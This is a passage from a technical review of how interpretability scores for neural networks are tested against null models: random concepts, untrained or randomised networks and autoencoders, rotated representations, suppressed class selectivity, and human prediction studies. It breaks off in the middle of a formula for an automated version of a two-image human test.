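The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, a matrix that here undoes the multiplication by PU. If the network's last layer multiplies a by W, then multiplying c by WU(PU)⁺ gives exactly the same result. Since WU(PU)⁺ is a single matrix, an ordinary linear classifier can learn it.

For example, let m be 2, and suppose the network outputs "lion" whenever z₁ − z₂ is positive. Suppose also that two random concepts are c₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ + 3z₂. Neither has a meaning, but 0.8c₁ − 0.6c₂ equals z₁ − z₂. A classifier that weights c₁ by 0.8 and c₂ by −0.6 therefore makes the same predictions as the network.

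Real representations fit these assumptions only approximately. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the activations from the random concepts, and its error fell steadily as the number of concepts grew. This shows that the random concepts retain information about the activations, but it does not prove that the classifier recovers it in this way.

### Named concepts with the wrong meaning

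No developer would use random concepts on purpose, but a concept with a sensible name may have little to do with that name. To test this, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of artificial images for which they knew the true concepts. Each image in the task shows one object with a shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. A classifier that guesses at random would be right about 2.8% of the time.

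Two classifiers received the same concept scores. One learned from examples to predict the class from the scores. The other applied the correct rule, under which an object that is red, striped and square belongs to the class of red striped squares. This rule works only if the score for "striped" indicates stripes.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy on the concepts | Accuracy of the learned classifier | Accuracy of the correct rule |
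|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, abstract patterns instead of objects | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, true labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

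The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show which concepts are wrong. The second row imitates the common practice of learning concepts from a separate set of labelled images. In the last three rows, another model labels the task's own images. Grounding DINO is an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text prompt describes, and the last row is VLG-CBM, a published method based on it. With VLG-CBM's concepts, the correct rule does barely better than guessing.

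The artificial images probably make VLG-CBM look worse than it would on photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural images, detects these concepts poorly in plain shapes on a white background. This may also explain why the accuracy on the concepts is as high as 0.85. An object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image, and a concept layer that nearly always predicts "absent" can have high accuracy even if its concepts are useless.

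A related problem is information leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts mean, and the classifier uses it. Suppose two bird species both have yellow bellies, but the "yellow belly" score is usually 0.91 for one and 0.87 for the other. The classifier can use this difference to tell the species apart, although the concept applies equally to both. Leakage can occur even when the concepts are perfectly accurate. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that an existing measure of leakage for Elements was higher for the concepts in the first row of the table (0.56) than for those in the second (0.41). A model can thus have little leakage but badly wrong concepts, or the reverse.

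### Measures that leave out task accuracy

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose examining the concept layer directly. They define it as faithful if its scores match the true concept labels as closely as possible on the task's own images, and they offer several ways to check this.

One check applies to concepts learned from a separate collection of images. It uses a classifier trained to distinguish the network's representations of that collection from its representations of the task's images. If this classifier is wrong on a share e of new examples, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On Elements, the divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors on the concepts. The check is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task. But the argument for it holds only if the concept has the same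 definition in both sets of images, and a high value is only a warning, because the sets may differ in ways that don't affect the concept.

For concepts that another model has labelled, the size of the labelling errors matters less than their pattern. Let c′(x) be the label that the model gives to image x, c*(x) the true label and f(x) the representation. Once a concept layer has learned the labels c′ as well as it can, the gradient of its loss on the true labels is proportional to the average of

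(c′(x) − c*(x)) · f(x)

If the errors are unrelated to the representation, this average is zero, and the layer is also the best possible one for the true labels. This is roughly what happened with the 25% random errors in the table. But if the labelling model marks "boat" whenever a picture contains water, the errors coincide with the activations for water, and the concept layer learns to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure the average size of the errors and their correlation with the network's activations.

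Developers need the true concept labels to compute these two quantities, but they usually turn to a labelling model because they don't have those labels. The correlation is also misleading by itself because, under the paper's theory, errors do harm only when they are both large and systematic. The correlation averages 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so ranking by correlation alone would make Grounding DINO the best choice, although the correct rule fails almost completely with its concepts.

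Another measure is the cosine similarity between each learned concept's direction and its true direction. It averages 0.02 both for the layer that learned from labels with random errors and for Grounding DINO. The correct rule reaches 0.98 with that layer but only 0.04 with Grounding DINO, so cosine similarity doesn't reflect the largest difference in the table. The two-classifier comparison is more convincing because it tests whether someone who takes the concept names at face value would reach the right answer, although it uses a fixed rule in place of that person.

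### Random words as concepts

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replaced the concept names with random words and changed nothing else in the method. They used the bird photographs of CUB-200, on which the original network is 76.67% accurate. They also measured how many concepts a model needs for a decision, called the number of contributing concepts. For each image and class, they ranked the concepts by the size of their contribution and counted how many it took to reach 95% of the total, then averaged the counts.

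VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy with random words as concepts, even when each decision used only one or two of them. This is possible because a language model lists concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO then looks for each concept only in photographs of that class. If "teapot" is on the list for cardinals, the detector looks for teapots only in photographs of cardinals, so every photograph labelled "teapot" shows a cardinal. The concept layer can then learn to predict "teapot" by recognising cardinals, and it can use the same shortcut for a relevant concept such as "red crest".

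De Santis and colleagues then ran the detector for every concept on every photograph. Accuracy dropped considerably for both random words and real concepts, though real concepts did slightly better when each decision used only a few concepts. Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder to find features of the network. GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, then names the features and labels about 1,000 photographs per concept. The real names were clearly more accurate than random words with three to five concepts per decision, but the two were about equally accurate from about ten concepts on.

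Even with this safer labelling, random words gave far better results than guessing, which would be right for one bird in 200. A likely reason is that the labelling model still responds to something in the picture, so each random word yields an arbitrary but consistent direction in the representation, much like a random projection. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier work which found that unrestricted linear classifiers can keep the original accuracy once there are about half as many concepts as dimensions. Their bird model has slightly more than half, with 278 concepts for 512 dimensions.

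Limiting the number of concepts per decision reduces leakage, because a few scores carry less hidden information than hundreds. This doesn't help when a single concept already stands for the class, as in the original VLG-CBM. Comparing the concepts with random words at the same limit reveals both problems, and the margin over random words is more informative than accuracy.

Correct predictions can also come with explanations that make little sense. In one example from De Santis and colleagues, another method, DN-CBM, correctly labels a skin lesion as a melanoma, but the two concepts that contribute most are "magnesium" and "ted". In another of their examples, the VLG-CBM variant with safer labelling correctly identifies a great grey shrike, partly because the picture does not show a "large black spider", which is also true of nearly every other bird picture in the dataset.

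### Untrained networks

Random concepts leave the network's abilities intact and remove the meaning of what people read from it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the abilities instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models, using models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared several versions:

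- the trained model;
- the model as it was before any training, which its developers have published;
- a model in which random numbers replace all weights, with the mean and variance of each weight matrix unchanged;
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the input;
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of every embedding, so that the same token looks different each time it occurs.

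Heap and colleagues drew 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, wrote an explanation of each feature from passages that activate it. They then ran fuzzing, the marked-token test from the first section, on the same model. The score is the AUROC of the model's judgements.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those of the noise control were close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstruct the activations were also broadly similar for the two versions. The gap between trained and randomised networks was clearer in small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters. This agrees with an earlier study cited by Heap and colleagues, in which explanation scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

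This failure is different from the one in concept bottleneck models. A language model with random weights can't predict text, yet its features get high fuzzing scores. Something other than accuracy keeps these scores high, so controlling for accuracy would not fix the problem.

### What the features of a random network respond to

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks had simpler features, and they measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. They took the passages that activate a feature most and computed the share pᵢ of its total activation that falls on each token i. The entropy is

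H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features depend more on meaning and context. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, because its features did not respond consistently to any token.

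One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to the token "trainers". It activates most strongly on passages about coaches at a tennis club, training devices for medical staff, and Asics shoes. The language model described the feature as responding to nouns for people who train others, along with units of measurement and abbreviations. A network that had learned English might treat the shoes differently, but the untrained one can respond only to the spelling. Even a vague explanation may be enough for the judge to identify the matching passages, because they all contain the same marked word.

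Class separability helps explain this if each token is treated as a class. Unless the input is noise, every occurrence of "trainers" enters the network as the same vector, and random layers do not scramble it completely. The occurrences stay close together and apart from other words, so an autoencoder can easily assign them their own feature. Heap and colleagues give a mathematical reason for part of this. If the input is a sum of a few features from a large set, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of the same few features in new directions. In their toy experiments, small random networks seemed to strengthen this structure. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

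Whether the high scores are a mistake depends on what the score is for. Fuzzing worked as a test of whether features have a consistent description, since it rated the noise control near chance. A person told that a feature responds to the word "trainers" would understand this and could predict the feature well. But a high score isn't evidence that the network has learned anything worth explaining. Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores don't distinguish trained models from randomised ones, not that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. Some individual features in the trained model had both a high score and high entropy, meaning they responded to many different tokens. In the randomised models, such features usually had low scores.

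According to a second-hand account in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and others accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring method. The way the test items are made is an obvious possible cause, but it probably doesn't explain the overlap. Chen found that delphi, the software that Heap and colleagues used, marks every non-matching passage at the same position. On items that Chen built this way, a rule that checks only this position reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.978 without reading the explanation. But if the judge had relied on such a clue, the noise control should also have scored well, because its items came from the same procedure. It scored near chance, although the version of the software may have been different.

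Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) propose such a measure in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*. They estimate how much each position in a passage influences a feature's activation and compute the entropy of that influence, so a feature that depends only on the current word scores low and one that depends on the wider context scores high. In pairs containing one feature of each kind, the measure ranked the two correctly 73–84% of the time. Lin and colleagues also found that, among features developers use to block harmful requests, most of the effective ones responded to position, not to harmful intent. The measure doesn't need a language model as judge, but it doesn't measure legibility, since abstract features may well be harder for people to understand.

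### Random features in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder, so the model's performance was the same in every comparison. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues tested three restricted versions: one with a random encoder fixed during training, one with a random decoder fixed during training, and a "soft-frozen" one whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

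In their main comparison, on Gemma-2-2B, the restricted autoencoder scores 0.87 on the explanation test and the fully trained one scores 0.90, where chance is 0.5. In single-feature probing, the scores are 0.69 and 0.72. They are 0.73 and 0.72 in causal editing, which tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about the city. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

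The closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is a weak null model. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of up to about 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional representation typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So training can turn a random direction a long way towards a real concept, and the encoder can learn without any restriction. High scores for such an autoencoder show how little the decoder has to move, but its features are far from random.

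The strictly random versions do worse on some tests. With a random decoder, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 with full training. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 in the explanation test. The random encoder is the relevant null model for that test because explanations describe when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The test therefore distinguishes learned features from random ones fairly well but not perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues found random-encoder features with coherent descriptions, and random mixtures of a trained network's activations will sometimes match a topic.

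Single-feature probing does worst in these tests. In one comparison, the fully trained autoencoder and the one with a random decoder both scored 0.70, but this tie is not very informative, because the probe uses only the activations, which the encoder was free to learn. The version with a random encoder still scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will happen to correlate with the concept. Chanin found that probing accuracy tracks the recovery of true features fairly well. The two findings are compatible, because a score can rank trained autoencoders in roughly the right order even if much of its level comes from choosing the best of many candidates.

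Small differences in explanation scores also call for caution because the test is unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text collection, the sample of activating passages, the language model that writes the explanation and the wording of the explanation. Chen reports that these choices affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did, and that fuzzing was the least stable test. The difference between scores of 0.87 and 0.90, from one run of one pipeline, could easily change in size or direction. This instability also makes it harder to tell trained networks from random ones using only 100 features per autoencoder.

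### Shuffled explanations

A more direct null model for an explanation score keeps the network and its features unchanged but gives the judge the explanation of a different feature. Chen did this with a simulation test, in which the judge reads an explanation and predicts how active the feature is on every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Over 49 features of GPT-2 small, a commercial model named Jev averaged 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both judges clearly used the explanations.

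Chen had to build new passages to get such a clean result. In the passages that the public site Neuronpedia stores for these features, the strongest activation is usually on the middle token, because the software cuts each passage around it. A rule that always predicts the middle token averages about 0.72 on these passages without any explanation, beating Jev's 0.478. When Chen cut the passages at random positions, the rule's score fell to 0.003. Chen therefore adds the condition that the judge has to beat rules that ignore the explanation when it is given the right explanation, but not when it is given a shuffled one.

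The fuzzing test has a similar remedy. Chen redistributed the marks so that matching and non-matching passages had the same number in the same kinds of positions. The score of the rule that counts marks dropped to 0.499, which is chance, while the score of a Llama judge that read the explanations changed by only 0.001. This judge's score therefore did not depend on the clue, even though it was available. A null model can thus also support a score by showing that it does not depend on the property removed. The shuffled explanations show that the judge needs the right explanation for the feature to succeed, but a correct explanation of a feature in an untrained network could pass the same test.

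## Experiments that change separability or the score and hold the other fixed

When a score and accuracy rise together across a set of networks, the networks usually also differ in size, design and training data, and any of these could raise both. An experiment that changes one property and holds the rest fixed can rule out such causes. The fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues doesn't change the score alone, because the term they added to raise it was a classification loss.

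In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the object-detecting units in one layer of each of several networks, then trained a linear classifier on that layer to recognise human actions in photographs. Networks with more object detectors tended to give higher accuracy. But the networks formed two clusters, those trained with human labels and those trained without, so the labels could explain much of the correlation. The network that gave the highest accuracy also had fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on scenes. The paper also reports an experiment that is much easier to interpret.

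### Matching units to labelled concepts

Network Dissection uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. The method processes each unit in four steps.

1. Run all the images through the network and record where in each image the unit is active, and how strongly.
2. Choose a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
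3. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the regions of each concept c, adding up pixels over all images:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if their intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect. The threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough to make the unit a lamp detector. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

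The score also depends on which labels Broden contains. A unit that responds to something Broden has no label for doesn't count, even if people could easily name it. Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for AlexNet, an early image network, after training it to recognise scenes. In its fifth convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had an interpretation raters accepted. For these units, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns those units detect.

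*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found a more basic fault in this family of scores: many common scores for explanations of units stayed the same after massive changes to the concept labels.

### Rotating the representation

Bau and colleagues multiplied the activations of the 256 units in that fifth layer by a random rotation matrix, which made each new unit a mixture of all the old ones. The number of concepts detected fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

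The rotation removes no information. If f(x) is the layer's output for an image x and g is the rest of the network, the original network computes g(f(x)). Replace g with a version that first applies Qᵀ, the reverse rotation, and the output is the same for every image:

g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeats the rotation ten times each on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and both kinds of network lose detectors.

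Bau and colleagues conclude that discriminative power neither guarantees interpretability nor requires it, and that interpretability is "a different quality that must be measured separately to be understood". The experiment supports this for their own score, but less directly for legibility, because the published human ratings cover only the unrotated units.

The result also contradicted an earlier claim from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which compared the images that most activate single units with those that most activate random directions and found both sets equally meaningful. The two studies looked at different things, and a few top images can look consistent even when the match fails elsewhere. In an example from the journal version, a random mixture seemed to detect heads, judging by its top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the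 best single unit.

### Limits of the rotation result

Rotation lowers the score for some network designs but not others. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each block of layers ends with a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero separately in each unit. This network lost detectors when rotated, as AlexNet had. A ResNet-50 without this final ReLU lost none, and a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks it, gained some.

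The ReLU acts on single units and not on mixtures of them, so it favors features that line up with single units. Without it, single units are no different from mixtures, so mixing them doesn't reduce the number of detectors. But the two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer detectors before mixing, so there were fewer to remove.

The same study shows that a rotation can reduce accuracy, depending on where it is applied. When the researchers rotated the values just before a ReLU in a small network, the later layers could not fully recover the lost accuracy, even after 50 more passes through the training data. Reordering and rescaling the units reduced accuracy much less. The rotation in AlexNet was harmless because the next layer begins with a weighted sum, which can absorb the reverse rotation.

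Single units may not be the best place to look for meaning, even though the score drops after a random rotation. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored directions by how similar their five most activating images looked. Their similarity measure predicted people's choices in an earlier experiment moderately well in early layers (an AUROC of up to 0.71) but worse in later ones, so they limited the main analysis to an early layer of a ResNet-50. There, directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than single units.

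Klindt and colleagues also had a program predict which of two images would activate a unit or direction more. Here too, the predictions were more accurate for directions than for units. The gap was largest when the program measured similarity by colour, and smaller when it compared only class labels. A test based on class labels would have missed part of what made these directions easier to recognise.

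The case for single units in language models has recently become stronger. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's computation can be described with as few units from certain layers as sparse autoencoder features. An explanation with fewer parts is shorter, but not necessarily clearer.

### Class selectivity

Rotation changes many properties of the units at once. A more targeted experiment changes only how strongly each unit prefers one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, measure this with the class selectivity index. If μ₁ is a unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ₂ is its average for all the other classes, then

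SI = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit that averages 6 on lions and 2 on everything else has an index of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Unlike the separability measure S, the index has no term for the spread within a class, and it changes when a constant is added to the activations. If a unit averages 1 on lions and 0 on everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases, its index is 1 and S for this single unit is 100. Adding 5 to all its activations lowers the index to 1/11, or about 0.09, but S is still 100, and a classifier that raises its cut-off by 5 makes the same decisions.

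Leavitt and Morcos added the index to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity index)

The average is taken over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. Training minimizes the loss, so a positive α encourages selectivity and a negative α suppresses it. They trained 20 networks for each setting, on CIFAR-10 or on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table shows the results of suppressing selectivity.

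| Network and dataset | Average index after ordinary training | Average index after suppression | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
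| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

Raising selectivity reduced accuracy much more. In ResNet-18, even the weakest setting significantly reduced accuracy, and at α = 5 it fell to about 25%. In ResNet-20, some units stopped responding to any input, which could have explained the loss. Leavitt and Morcos tested this with an activation function that keeps all units active, and accuracy still fell sharply.

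A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity into mixtures of units, much as Bau and colleagues' rotation moved concepts. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared the representations of penalised and ordinary networks using a measure unaffected by rotations and added constants. Penalised networks still differed more from ordinary networks than from each other. Leavitt and Morcos also searched each layer for the rotation that gives the highest selectivity. This maximum was lower in penalised networks, so the selectivity had not simply moved.

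The last two convolutional layers were an exception, as the maximum hardly changed there however strong the penalty was. This makes sense because the final classifier can only take weighted sums of its inputs. If the network is still accurate, its last representation must still separate the classes, even when no single unit does.

Two networks with the same accuracy can differ several times over in how selective their units are, and a score that depends on selectivity would rank them differently, whether or not people understand one better. Researchers therefore have to control for both accuracy and class separability. It also matters whether separability refers to single units or to the whole representation, because Bau and colleagues' rotation changed what the units respond to but left S unchanged. Leavitt and Morcos changed the selectivity of units but did not report S, and neither team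 asked people to interpret the altered networks.

Leavitt and Morcos rejected several existing measures of selectivity because they relate a unit's activity to the accuracy of the network's output. Using one of them would have made accuracy part of the property they were trying to vary.

### Selectivity early in training

It is odd that networks acquire class selectivity if they can do without most of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity in ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

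Ranadive and colleagues applied the same penalty, at a strength of α = −20, to the early and middle layers only. Networks penalised from the start were significantly less accurate, but those first penalised at any point they tried from epoch 1 to epoch 5 performed about as well as unpenalised ones. Encouraging extra selectivity in the first epochs didn't help. The selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network therefore seem to be left over from the beginning of training, when they mattered more.

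Experiments that switched off units in trained networks support the same conclusion. Removing the most selective units reduced accuracy less than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last layers. A description such as "this unit responds to lions" may therefore be accurate for a unit in the middle of the network but reveal little about how the network recognises lions.

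These results also show that comparing snapshots of one network during training can mislead. Selectivity in the middle layers rises during the first epoch, then falls while the network is still improving. A score that follows selectivity would therefore make the network look more interpretable as it improves in the first epoch and less interpretable as it improves after that.

Some attempts to raise selectivity reduce accuracy little or not at all. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, added learned gates to the last convolutional layer only. In some training epochs, the gates let each unit's activation through only for images of the one or few classes assigned to it. The gates are removed in the other epochs and when the finished network is in use. On CIFAR-10, a score for how much each unit's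 activation reveals about its most closely related class rose from 0.112 to 0.160, and accuracy stayed at about 92%. On ImageNet, the score rose from 0.551 to 0.626, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%.

Liang and colleagues describe the resulting networks as more interpretable and argue that units that respond to many classes are a main obstacle to understanding. The score measures only how closely units are linked to classes, not what in the image the units respond to.

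### Selectivity and what people see

Researchers still use selectivity to look for interpretable units. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), named after hypothetical brain cells that each respond to a single person or thing, reports moderately selective units in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. But the same unit can score very differently on different measures of selectivity.

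Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in AlexNet that looks like a detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, and its class selectivity index is 0.92. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs don't activate it at all, and at the threshold that best separates monarchs from the rest, more than 99% of the photographs above it show something else. Someone who had seen only the top 60 would be badly wrong about what else activates the unit.

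Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit isn't a butterfly detector. Its false alarms are partly due to monarchs making up less than 0.2% of the photographs. A unit that wrongly responds to even a small share of the others will therefore respond to many more wrong images than right ones. The unit scores 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that adds the share of monarchs above the threshold to the share of other photographs below it, then subtracts 1.

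They also compared selectivity with what people see. For each unit, participants looked at 100 computer-generated images that strongly activated it and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. In the fifth convolutional layer, at least 80% of participants said yes for only 4.3% of units. For these units, the class with the highest selectivity index never matched the object that people named. In one case people saw dogs, but the index was highest for computer monitors. The two matched for 19% of such units in the next layer and for 95% in the output layer, where training assigns each unit to a class.

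The zero is based on about 11 units. Participants were also told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the study understates how many units people could make sense of. Even so, the results suggest that selectivity is a reasonable guide to what people see in output units but a poor guide for units inside the network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested another simple property, how concentrated a unit's activation is in one part of the image, and found only weak rank correlations with how easy people find the unit to understand, between −0.24 and 0.14.

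### Changing the units and asking people

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed how language models process information and then had people judge the units. They replaced the usual activation function in certain layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and it gives the largest numbers by far the largest shares. It turns a signal concentrated in one unit, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), into about (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), so that unit keeps nearly all of the total. It turns a signal spread over four units, (1, 1, 1, 1), into 0.25 in each. The function therefore favours features that occupy a single unit.

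The change alone reduced performance as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales the activations brought performance back to about that of ordinary models. With both changes, the share of units for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60% in randomised, blinded tests. The increase was smaller in the largest models.

This is better evidence about legibility than a change in the number of matched concepts, because people judged the units and performance stayed about the same. But the test recorded only whether someone could quickly think of an explanation, which is easier than using it to predict the unit's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the rescaling lets some features through spread across units, at activations too small to notice. People may then be able to explain a larger share of units while other features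 of the same model become harder to find.

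## Asking people what a model's features respond to

Researchers can show people some images that activate a unit and ask them to predict its response to new ones, which is a stricter test than asking them to explain the unit. The resulting score does not depend directly on the network's accuracy, because a participant can predict a unit's response correctly whether or not the network classifies the image correctly.

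### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed such a test for GoogLeNet, an image network from the mid-2010s. They tested its channels, each of which responds to the same pattern at every position in an image. For each channel, they averaged the activation over all positions to get one number per image, then ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by that number.

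1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the channel strongly on the right of the screen, and nine that activate it least on the left.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from near the top of the ranking and one from the very bottom.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they expect to activate the channel strongly, and says how confident they are on a scale from 1 to 3.
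4. The participant learns which photograph was correct.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, ten people who knew this type of network were right 92% of the time across 45 channels. Their accuracy fell to 82%, and they took about 3.7 seconds longer to answer, when the reference images were synthetic. A program had optimised these images to activate the channel as strongly or as weakly as possible. With no reference images, accuracy was close to 50%, so the two photographs alone were not enough to work out the answer. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

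Participants could choose correctly without being able to say what the channel responded to. Three of them said that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not explain how the participants had done it. They had made the task as easy as possible to find an upper limit on how much the images help, and they warn that the result does not show whether the images would help with other purposes, such as comparing different networks.

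In a related experiment from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants decided which of two grey squares, placed over different parts of an image, would change a unit's activation more. People who saw synthetic reference images were right 68% of the time, and people who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because covering the main object is usually a good guess. The reference images therefore added about eight percentage points. Comparing the 68% with the 50% expected from random guessing would overstate their benefit as eighteen points.

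### Nine models compared

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used the two-image task to compare nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model, spread evenly over its layers, and collected answers from 30 people per unit. Online workers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

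With natural reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did no better on the more accurate ones. No model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest in the comparison. With synthetic images, people did somewhat worse on the more accurate models.

Most differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant. The researchers chose the number of units to detect differences of about ten percentage points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice, so the study could have missed smaller differences in how easy the models are to understand. It is good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but only weak evidence on whether there is a small one.

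The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The researchers repeated the task for two models with less extreme photographs in the middle of the screen, taken from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Success dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. It dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. A unit's score on the easy task had little to do with how much its score fell. Participants could recognise what excites a unit most but knew little about the rest of its behaviour. The top 60 photographs for AlexNet's "butterfly" unit would similarly mislead anyone who saw only those.

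### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Testing those nine models cost about $12,000 and covered only a small fraction of their units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the two-image task with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Klindt and colleagues had tried this with an older similarity measure, which matched people's choices moderately well only in early layers.

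Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two photographs in the middle. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph q and a set E, the probability of a correct choice is

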